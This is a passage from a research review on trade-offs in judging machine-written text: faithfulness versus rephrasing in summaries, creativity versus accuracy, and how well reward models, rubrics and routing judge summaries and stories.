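This is probably because some systems were better than others at everything. Each system could still face a trade-off, just as richer people can own both bigger houses and bigger cars but still have to choose how to spend their next pound.

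Coherence has the weakest link with faithfulness, partly because some systems build a summary by selecting whole sentences from the article, and sentences from different parts often don't follow on from one another. Two of these systems, NeuSum and BanditSum, scored 4.98 and 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 3.22 and 3.28 for coherence. However, BART, a language model that writes its own sentences, scored 4.94 for faithfulness and 4.18 for coherence, so a better system could do well on both.

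The clearest conflict is between abstractiveness and faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues ranked systems by the share of two-word phrases in their summaries that did not occur in the source, and compared this with the experts' ranking for faithfulness. The rank correlation was −0.54, so in roughly 77% of pairs of systems, the one with more new phrases was less faithful. The share of new phrases had almost no correlation with coherence (0.03). The least faithful system, rated 3.27, was trained partly with a reward for novel phrases, although its designers had changed other things too.

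*FEQA* (2020) describes the same pattern for individual summary sentences, which contained factual errors more often as they became more abstractive. This is to be expected, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning, while copying it usually does not. But comparing different systems cannot show whether rephrasing caused the errors or whether the systems that rephrased most were also the least capable.

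### Forcing one model to rephrase

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, dealt with this problem by varying the amount of rephrasing within a single model. When BART chose its words, they multiplied the probability of a candidate summary by a penalty for each passage it copied. For a copied passage of $n$ words, the penalty was

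$$\lambda_h(n) = 2^{-n^2/h^2},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the probability is halved. With $h = 4$, copying four words in a row multiplies the probability by 1/2, and copying eight in a row multiplies it by 1/16. Two separate four-word passages cost only 1/4 in total, so the model can keep short phrases and names but has to break up long quotations. Dividing by the penalty instead of multiplying has the reverse effect and makes the model copy more.

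Dreyer and colleagues repeated this with four versions of BART trained on different news collections. Workers then checked one sentence from each of 10,200 summaries against the source. They call the result "factuality", but it is faithfulness in the sense used here. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of summaries judged faithful, with an abstractiveness score from 0 to 100 in brackets. The last column is an estimate from each version's trend line.

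| Training data | Most copying | No penalty or bonus | Most rephrasing | Estimated faithfulness at abstractiveness 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8 (9.7) | 91.2 (17.6) | 76.7 (70.8) | 84.4 |
| Multi-News, first 800 words of input | 82.2 (26.8) | 73.5 (37.0) | 53.5 (76.2) | 68.9 |
| Multi-News, first 500 words of input | 73.5 (33.6) | 66.5 (45.9) | 46.5 (79.7) | 64.4 |
| XSum (BBC) | 53.7 (55.8) | 45.3 (80.8) | 40.7 (88.3) | 56.7 |

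Faithfulness fell in every row as rephrasing increased. One article reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington had made its debut in a five-minute live stream. Two moderately rephrased summaries were correct, but the most heavily rephrased one said that the cub was born that Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

The differences between the rows are at least as important. At the same level of abstractiveness, the version trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles was faithful about 28 percentage points more often than the version trained on XSum. The training data can explain this gap. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and the rest as the source, so the summary often contains details that aren't in the source. The two Multi-News versions differ only in how much of the articles the model received. The shorter cut removed more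 of the material on which the human-written summaries relied, and Dreyer and colleagues conclude that this version learned to hallucinate more. In both cases, the training examples rewarded unsupported statements. Better data would reduce such errors without making the summaries less abstractive.

The experiment is also an imperfect test of rephrasing, because the penalty pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen, and this may cause some of the errors. A model trained to paraphrase well might make fewer errors at the same level of abstractiveness.

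Dreyer and colleagues also proposed a combined score for comparing systems fairly, equal to two thirds of the faithfulness percentage plus one third of the abstractiveness score. It would make a poor reward. The CNN/Daily Mail version scores 66.7 without any penalty and 74.7 with the strongest one, even though faithfulness drops from 91.2% to 76.7%, because a 53-point gain in abstractiveness outweighs the 14.5-point loss in faithfulness. A fixed weighted sum can therefore favour a summariser that is wrong in almost a quarter of the sentences checked, even when faithfulness counts double.

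### When better faithfulness just means more copying

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new training method can appear to improve faithfulness when it has only made the model copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, designed a comparison to detect this. Their measure of copying is coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that occur in the source. They built a trade-off curve as follows:

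1. They calculated the coverage of every human-written summary in a training set.
2. They sorted the examples by coverage and divided them into four groups, from the most abstractive to the most copied.
3. They trained a separate copy of BART on each group, without doing anything else to improve faithfulness.
4. Each of the four models summarised the same 200 articles, and three people judged whether each summary was faithful.
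5. They plotted each model's average coverage against its faithfulness and used the four points as a curve.

On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, the four points were 71.8% faithfulness at 50.3% coverage, 79.5% at 60.6%, 86.7% at 73.6%, and 89.2% at 86.9%. The curve shows how much faithfulness a developer can get just by choosing training examples that copy more. A method that improves the model's ability to paraphrase should produce a point above that curve.

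The next table compares four systems with this curve, whose points are joined by straight lines. "Loss truncation" drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, which often contain unsupported content. "Supported words only" trains the model only on the summary words that an automatic checker marks as supported. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes one summary from each of the four models and picks the most abstractive one that a checker trained on human judgments classifies as faithful.

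| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Supported words only | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Both established methods beat ordinary training, but neither reached the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from copying. On their second dataset, which contains how-to articles, training on supported words rose above the curve, but loss truncation again did not reach it.

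Their conclusion may be a little too strong. Moving along the curve from 76.1% to 79.6% coverage adds only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, whereas loss truncation gained 3.8 points over ordinary training, so extra copying doesn't account for the whole gain. The comparison does establish that a much simpler method, training on a suitable quarter of the data, works about as well. The differences are also small for a test on 200 articles, where sampling error is around two points.

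Another experiment shows more directly that summaries can be both faithful and abstractive. Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to choose the most faithful of the four summaries of each article, breaking ties in favour of the most abstractive. The chosen summaries had 98.0% faithfulness at 63.6% coverage, making them far more faithful than those from ordinary training and also more abstractive. No real system could do this, since people would have to check every summary first, and using the same judgments to choose and score the summaries somewhat inflates the result. But the experiment shows that small models had already written faithful paraphrases for almost every article, and that the difficulty was in recognising them.

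For this reason, a correlation across outputs does not show that training has to trade one criterion for the other. The correlation only describes the texts that certain models wrote. Reinforcement learning can make the rare good outputs more common if the reward scores them above the others. Otherwise, copying is the easy way to raise a faithfulness score.

### Newer models and welcome additions

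BART is tiny by current standards, and large general-purpose models may not show the same conflict. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark errors in summaries of the same passages, mostly short, by ten models released up to 2024. Even the best model had a clear, unwelcome hallucination in 39% of its summaries. That figure greatly overstates the ordinary error rate, because the researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, and some of the passages had been written to trick models.

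FaithBench distinguishes three kinds of hallucination. "Unwanted" ones contradict the passage or add something that is neither supported nor true. "Benign" ones are also absent from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them, and a reader would accept or even welcome them. "Questionable" ones are cases that people may classify differently. A true remark about the age of Aldermere's market would be benign in a summary of the council notice, and Ruth Pell's quotation would be unwanted.

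The definition of hallucination affects how models rank. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted but tied for seventh when all three kinds did, because it often added benign information. A reward that penalises every unsupported statement would discourage those additions. Whether that improves a summary depends on what the user wants from it, so a better detector cannot settle the question.

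Even specialists found it hard to separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Bao and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion, it was 0.75 on summaries that were plainly faithful or plainly wrong, but it fell to 0.68 when benign cases counted as faithful and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category.

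Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used these annotations to build an automatic evaluator called FaithJudge. It gives a language model the summary to be checked, along with other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and explained the errors. On FaithBench, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is the average of its success rates on faithful and on hallucinated summaries. The best detector without such examples reached 68.8%, and guessing would give 50%. FaithJudge still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations. Among the borderline cases, it classed 34 of 84 benign summaries and 38 of 67 questionable ones as hallucinated, and the rest as faithful.

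Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only faithfulness, so a model could avoid hallucinations by copying all or part of the article. A trade-off curve would expose this shortcut, but neither they nor Bao and colleagues report how far each summary departs from its source's wording, so their results don't show where the newer models fall on such a curve. The studies show that models which rephrase heavily still made errors in 2024. They don't show that those models would have made fewer errors by rephrasing less, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so it is unsettled whether the trade-off persists.

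### Why the most probable story is dull

Open-ended writing has a different conflict, between how probable a text is and how good it is, which appears even before anyone rates the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the most probable story is usually dull.

Suppose a story has 20 points where something happens next, and at each one the model gives 60% probability to a conventional event and divides the other 40% among many less expected ones. The single most probable story takes the conventional option all 20 times. If the model instead chose at random according to its probabilities, only about one story in 27,000 would do so, and the average story would contain eight less expected events. The most probable text is therefore very unlike a typical one. It can also be repetitive, because a model tends to assign a phrase a higher probability once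 it has appeared, and always taking the most likely word can make it repeat the same text in a loop.

Choosing words more freely solves this problem but raises the risk that a word will derail the story. Small risks per word that would hardly matter in a one-sentence summary add up over a long story. If each word has a 0.1% chance of derailing the story, a 500-word story has about a 61% chance of avoiding all such words. If looser sampling raises the risk to 1% per word, that chance falls to less than 1%.

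A common compromise, nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely words and chooses among the rest. It keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, so it keeps fewer words when the probability is concentrated on a few. It might keep only "Tuesday" as the day of the council meeting, but 95 of a hundred equally likely names for the baker. It cannot help when the model gives the wrong word a high probability, or when a likely word contradicts something written ten pages earlier.

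Such contradictions are especially a problem for inventive stories, because each invented fact has to fit all the others. A story with 10 established facts has 45 pairs of facts, and one with 100 has 4,950. Adding detail therefore makes a story richer but also gives it more ways to fail on logical consistency, such as an iPhone in Victorian London. Most pairs are unrelated, though, and a model that keeps track of its plot can add many details without a contradiction.

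### Unusual answers that also have to be true

Creativity and truth are hard to compare in fiction, where a false statement is not an error. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty with CREATE, a test of 931 questions that allow many answers but require them to be true. A typical task is to find different ways of connecting the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One answer is that Abdul-Jabbar studied at the University of California, Los Angeles, which employs the mathematician Terence Tao, a member of the academy. The test measures the ability to find unexpected links, which is only one part of what a good storyteller needs.

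The score, called creative utility, rewards a large set of strong and different answers:

$$s = \sum_{i} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, f(u_i)\, \min_{j<i} d(u_i, u_j).$$

Here $f(u_i)$ is the quality of answer $i$, from 1 to 5, and depends on its weakest link. Being someone's stepdaughter is a strong link because few people are, while having attended the same university is a weak one. The distance $d$ runs from 0 for a near-duplicate to 1 for a completely different answer, and is set to 1 for the first answer. $\gamma$ represents the user's patience with a long list. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a first answer of quality 4 adds 4 points, and a second of the same quality at a distance of 0.5 adds 1.8.

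An answer with any false link adds nothing to the normal score, so the score works like a gated reward. Wadhwa and colleagues also calculated the score without this condition. The table shows both versions for five models, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Model | Ignoring accuracy | Fully accurate answers only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.30 | 13.41 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.70 | 10.41 | 44% |
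| gpt-oss-120b | 16.92 | 9.05 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.89 | 8.73 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.27 | 8.74 | 34% |

Wadhwa and colleagues describe a trade-off between factuality and utility, and their scores fall steadily as they require a larger share of each answer's links to be true. Part of this decline is automatic, because a stricter filter can only remove answers and so can't raise any model's score. But the size of the loss differs between models, which is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro was 3% behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 when accuracy wasn't required and 22% behind when it was.

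Comparisons between models give mixed support for a conflict between utility and accuracy. GPT-5 had lower utility than Claude Sonnet 4.6 before the accuracy check but made fewer false claims, as expected if there is a trade-off. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, with 77% and 76% of their links correct, yet Gemini's score before the check was 41% higher. Caution does seem to reduce utility, since a model that holds back every doubtful idea will also lose some good ones. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result partly to its reluctance to give answers that might be false.

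Errors in the accuracy check may exaggerate the conflict. A language model did the checking, and one of the researchers compared its verdicts with 346 links checked by hand. The model caught 94% of the false links but also rejected 23% of the true ones, often because they involved little-known people or works. Those links are the most likely to surprise a reader, so rewarding only output that passes such a check could train a model to prefer familiar facts. The resulting loss of originality would come from gaps in the checker's knowledge rather than from a conflict between truth and creativity.

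CREATE also provides evidence that different models give similar answers. For 300 questions, Wadhwa and colleagues took each model's strong, accurate answers and measured the distance to the nearest answer from the other models. The average distance was 0.02 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Asking GPT-5-mini to be creative raised its average only from 0.02 to 0.03. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for different ones raised the distance to 0.06, while average quality fell slightly, from 3.76 to 3.60. However, a few of the most interesting connections came from only one model. Some similarity is expected, because there are only so many strong, true connections between two people. Stories have no such limit, so these figures are weak evidence of how similar models' plots are.

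### What an overall judgment leaves out

All of these studies assess the criteria separately, but most reward models are trained on comparisons that record only which text is better. There are several signs that this overall judgment loses information, particularly about faithfulness.

In Fabbri and colleagues' study, paid workers and experts scored the same four criteria under the same instructions, but the two groups' scores were almost uncorrelated. The workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that a general impression of quality may have influenced each score. If so, asking for more scores will not by itself produce more information. Time and discussion seem to matter more. The three experts initially agreed with one another less than the workers did (0.41 against 0.49). They reached 0.71 only after re-examining their largest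 disagreements in a second round, a step missing from preference datasets that collect one quick judgment per pair.

Readers may also prefer the less faithful text when they judge it on other qualities. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare ordinary summaries with moderately rephrased ones for informativeness and coherence. On CNN/Daily Mail, people preferred the rephrased summaries, although rephrasing had reduced faithfulness from 91.2% to 87.0%. A reward based on those preferences would have pushed the model towards less faithful summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, did not reflect the drop in faithfulness either, rising slightly from 41.0 to 41.5. On XSum, however, people preferred the ordinary summaries, and the results on Multi-News were mixed.

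Automatic judges have a similar problem when they give one overall score. Wadhwa and colleagues asked three language models to rate the creativity of whole sets of answers, and the judges' agreement was 0.31. When the same models instead estimated accuracy and the strength of each link, and the formula combined their estimates, agreement rose to 0.76. All three judges put Gemini 3 Pro first when they rated creativity directly, but the formula put GPT-5 first whichever judge supplied the estimates.

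Greater agreement doesn't prove that the formula is right, since judges can agree on the wrong measure. Two of the researchers rated the creativity of answers to 105 questions, and their average ratings correlated moderately (0.55) with the formula's scores. Their rating guide covered variety and recognisable connections, but not truth.

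## Tests of reward models on different kinds of writing

In principle, one learned reward model could penalise Ruth Pell's quotation in a summary and reward it in a story. Researchers test how well existing reward models work on different tasks by collecting pairs of texts for which people have chosen the better one, and counting how often the model gives that text the higher score. Random guessing would be right for half the pairs on average.

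Most of these tests compare two designs. A sequence classifier, the usual design, reads a text and returns a score directly. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning.

### Choosing between two competent texts

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses meant to separate taste from correctness. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request, in eight genres from poetry to functional documents such as meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors or factual problems, or ignored the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at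 least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts passed a check for large differences in length.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Design | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1 | 52.0 |
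| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The classifiers average 52.7%, which is little better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is the best model's English score. The three generative models average about 64.6% over both languages, so their advantage is about 12 points rather than 29. That advantage depends heavily on RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, without which the generative average falls to 58%. In English, the best classifier matches the 14-billion-parameter generative model.

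Two of the classifiers, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English average and the same score in seven of the eight genres, and they differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both rows raises the classifiers' average only to 54.7%, so the overall result doesn't change.

The evidence for variation between genres is weaker. *Beyond Correctness* emphasises that AceMath-7B scored 61.5% on Chinese role-playing but 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were about 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got two of them right. Random guessing would do that badly about once in 30 attempts, and the paper reports 64 such scores for classifiers, so one this low could be due to chance. The much larger collection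 in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), with 317 million judgments across 42 tasks in seven creative domains, should allow firmer comparisons between genres.

The matching for length is also looser than it sounds. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap between the averages. A reward model that favours long texts could still gain some accuracy from the difference in length.

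The same benchmark gives a reason to doubt that written reasoning makes a model a good judge of prose. Fourteen general-purpose language models with no special training in judging writing averaged 53.9%. Those that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason in this way, scored 68.7%.

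### Stories ranked by readers' votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) obtained very different results in *LitBench*, which uses human-written stories. The stories come from a Reddit forum where users respond to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. Because older stories have more time to collect votes, a story counted as better than another for the same prompt if it had clearly more votes despite being posted later. Fein and colleagues also removed pairs until the better story was the longer one only half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

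A classifier trained on these pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time, as did a generative reward model that named the better story without first explaining its reasoning. The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to write out its reasoning first, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72%.

Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. Two less carefully selected collections, with 395,000 and about a million pairs, produced classifiers whose accuracy levelled off at around 65% and 70%. One of these classifiers strongly favoured the longer story.

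In LitBench, classifiers do well and written reasoning lowers accuracy, whereas in WritingPreferenceBench most classifiers do poorly and the best model reasons before it chooses. Differences in training probably explain much of this. The LitBench classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum that Fein and colleagues used to test them. The WritingPreferenceBench classifiers were trained on other data, and one was designed to judge mathematics.

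Training on stories is not always enough to make a classifier good at judging them, though. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained both classifier and generative reward models on story preferences and tested them on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The best classifier agreed with the screenwriters on 54.1% of pairs, while a generative model of the same size, which reasoned before deciding, agreed on 68.3%. Only about 4,000 of the training pairs had human labels, and the rest were pairs on which several language models agreed. A classifier may need more examples than that to learn what readers value in a story.

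The way a model learns to reason also seems to matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used LitBench's stories but replaced the votes with the verdicts of a large reward model they had trained on those votes. A 4-billion-parameter model agreed with these verdicts 60.0% of the time before training. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to only 64.7%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct verdicts, regardless of its reasoning, raised it to 83.2%. LitBench tested only imitated reasoning, so its result does not count against reasoning in general. In *Rewarding Creativity*, a 32-billion-parameter model also improved with reinforcement learning, from 63.1% after imitation to 68.3%.

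The benchmarks also measure different kinds of approval. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, which suits a forum where readers vote quickly. Trained annotators may look for other things. They also compared texts by language models, which may differ less from one another than stories by thousands of amateurs. Nobody has varied the training data, the reasoning and the type of judge one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

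### The same reward model in other domains

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models in six domains. In most domains, the model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "Focus" domain tests whether a model can tell a relevant answer from one that has drifted off the request. The "Ties" domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

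| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |

No model in the table is best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well ahead in mathematics but behind two much smaller models in factuality. The classifier in the last row was also tested in WritingPreferenceBench. In the table, it picks the accurate response out of four 69.9% of the time, which means it gets between 70% and 90% of individual pairs right. In WritingPreferenceBench, it chose correctly between two competent pieces of English prose only 53.1% of the time. It can evidently recognise many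 errors but cannot tell good writing from merely correct writing.

A single reward model may still serve several domains despite these differences. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of preferences, one more helpful for factuality and the other for focus and safety. Training on both collections gave a better average than training on either alone, whichever language model they started from. This fits the theoretical point that pooling comparisons does little harm when the request makes clear which standard applies.

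The tests so far measure whether a reward model recognises a good response to one request. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether its ranking changes when the request does. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in contrasting styles. They then had a model rewrite the request in four ways, so that each response was the right one for one version. For a question about armed robbery, the right response to one version is a precise legal definition, and the right response to another is an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers.

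A reward model that ignored the request would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would judge exactly half the pairs correctly and put the right response first in exactly a quarter of cases. The best model tested judged 70% of pairs correctly and put the right response first about 49% of the time. On writing tasks, the figures were 68% and 45%. The best reward models therefore adjust to the request, but they still put a wrong response first about half the time, even though the request states what the user wants.

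Classifiers did better than generative models on the writing tasks in *RMGAP*, the reverse of the result in WritingPreferenceBench. However, the generative models in *RMGAP*'s main comparison were general-purpose models not specifically trained as judges, which again suggests that training matters more than design. The styles in *RMGAP* also differ in things like formality and length, not in how much invented content they contain. The same method could test whether a reward model would reject Ruth Pell's quotation in a summary and accept it in a story, but neither *RMGAP* nor *RewardBench 2* does this.

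### Criteria that change with the request

Developers can explicitly design the reward to weight quality criteria differently for different kinds of writing, rather than relying on a reward model to learn to do so. There are several ways to do this, each of which gives up a "single reward" in a different sense.

An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. A language model reads the request and the response, and an added layer predicts 19 separate scores, such as helpfulness and correctness. Most of these scores tend to rise with wordiness, so ArmoRM subtracts enough of the wordiness score from each to remove the correlation:

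$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

A small gating network then reads only the request $x$ and produces weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

The gating network learns its weights from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, so nobody has to specify how much faithfulness should count for each kind of request.

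Varying the weights by request solves the problem that fixed weights caused in the council example. If ArmoRM puts 80% of the weight on faithfulness for a summary request, the plain text wins, as before. If it puts only 20% there for a story request, the version with Ruth Pell wins by 0.78 to 0.36. But ArmoRM is still one learned scorer that returns one number. For any single request, that number is a weighted sum, so ArmoRM could not select the balanced newsletter draft.

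On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary classifier from which Wang and colleagues built it scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gating network, because ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings and included a correction for wordiness.

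Another approach keeps several reward models and chooses one for each comparison. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, call their version BayesianRouter, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The steps are as follows:

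1. Before training, four small reward models judge 50,402 pairs with known answers, and the developer records which of them were right about each pair.
2. A router learns from these records to predict which reward model is most reliable for a given request and pair of responses.
3. During training, the language model writes new responses. For each pair, the router draws a random estimate of every reward model's usefulness from a range of plausible values, and picks the one with the highest draw. A reward model with an uncertain record has a wide range, so it still gets an occasional turn.
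4. The chosen reward model picks the better response, and the language model trains on that choice.
5. The router raises or lowers its estimate for that reward model, depending on how small the training loss was.

Routing uses four reward models, but only one judges each pair. On AlpacaEval-2, a test of following general instructions, the language model trained with routing won 63.2% of comparisons with the version before this training. Using the best single reward model throughout gave 61.9%, and letting all four vote gave 60.8%. On school mathematics problems, the accuracies were 75.7%, 74.5% and 74.2%, in the same order. Across all five benchmarks, routing gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points over the best single reward model. None of the benchmarks specifically tests summaries or stories.

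The router did much better than the best single reward model on familiar data, but only slightly better on new data. Wu and Lu tested the version from step 2 on pairs that at least one of the four reward models had judged correctly. On pairs similar to its training data, the router was right 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single reward model. On pairs from *RewardBench 2*, the router was right 87.9% of the time, against 87.7%. One reward model judged 90.1% of the mathematics pairs correctly, but the router, which could have used that model every time, judged 86.8% correctly. Using the best reward model for each domain would have beaten the router in four of the five domains, although a developer would need to know in advance which model that was.

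The updates during training also added little accuracy, raising it from 87.9% to 88.2% in a simulation with known answers. One likely reason is that the training loss is a poor measure of whether a reward model is right. The loss is small when the language model is already more likely to produce the chosen response, so a reward model can score well by choosing responses that the language model already tends to produce.

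The third approach is to write new criteria for every request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this to medicine and science. Each prompt gets its own checklist, or rubric, a judge decides how well a response meets the items, and the result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j(x)\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j(x)},$$

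where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 if it does not. A checklist for summarising the council notice might ask whether the text mentions the vote on Mill Lane and whether the notice supports every quotation. One for the story might ask whether a character has something to lose. Ruth Pell's line would fail the summary's checklist and help with the story's.

Rubrics therefore use neither one criterion for every task nor a fixed weighted sum. They can still produce one number, and one judge model can mark every checklist. The difficulty shifts to writing a good checklist. If the summary's checklist did not mention unsupported quotations, the reward would not penalise them.

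A model can write useful rubrics for itself, at least in medicine. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model combined several of its own attempts into a reference answer and derived a rubric from it. For all three models tested, training with these rubrics worked better than training with a judge that checked whether a response matched the reference answer. For two of the three, it worked about as well as training with physician-written rubrics.

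Checklists also combine well with rewards that a program can verify. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same split within a single checklist, for tasks that involve images. If an item has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. A judge model handles the vaguer items. This method would suit summaries, since a program can check the day of the meeting but not whether the text reads well.

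For creative writing, *UniCreative* (2026) used a generative reward model that generates its own principles before comparing two texts. It agreed with people's preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best classifiers. Fein and colleagues report the same figures for Claude and the classifiers on LitBench. Criteria that adapt to the text therefore seem to help a little, though a good classifier comes close without them.

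### From fixed pairs to training

A reward model that is accurate on a benchmark may still be a poor one to train against. The benchmark's texts are fixed, but a language model in training keeps shifting its writing towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

LitBench suggests that a reward model's accuracy may depend on the kind of writing it judges. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to compare the stories that their classifier ranked best and worst. People chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. The classifier had agreed with readers' votes on 78% of pairs by human authors, even though many of those pairs were presumably much closer in quality. The people comparing the models' stories were paid workers rather than Reddit users, so different tastes may explain part of the drop.

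Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two practical uses. In the first, a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses. In the second, they used each of 17 reward models in a full training run. Very weak reward models gave poor results, and all the reasonably good ones led to about the same performance, except that some with top scores hardly helped because they came from a different family of language models than the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

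Raychev and colleagues trained smaller reward models to reproduce their large reward model's judgments of stories. Some reasoned before answering, and others answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning models were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. The researchers then used each smaller model to train a story-writing model. In seven of eight comparisons, the large model rated the stories higher at the peak of training when the smaller model answered immediately.

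Further training could make a reward model more accurate but less useful. A version saved late in training agreed with the large reward model on 82.3% of fixed pairs, but an earlier version that agreed on 79.2% produced a better story-writer. The story-writer also lost its gains when it was trained for a long time. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reward model, its rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained reward model of the same size, though far less accurate, gave a rating of 542 at the same stage.

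The large reward model also answers without reasoning, so its judgements may be biased towards the preferences of the smaller models that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model as judge, the stories from the side without reasoning won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a clear preference. The finding that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to training is therefore better supported than the finding that reasoning makes a reward model a worse guide.

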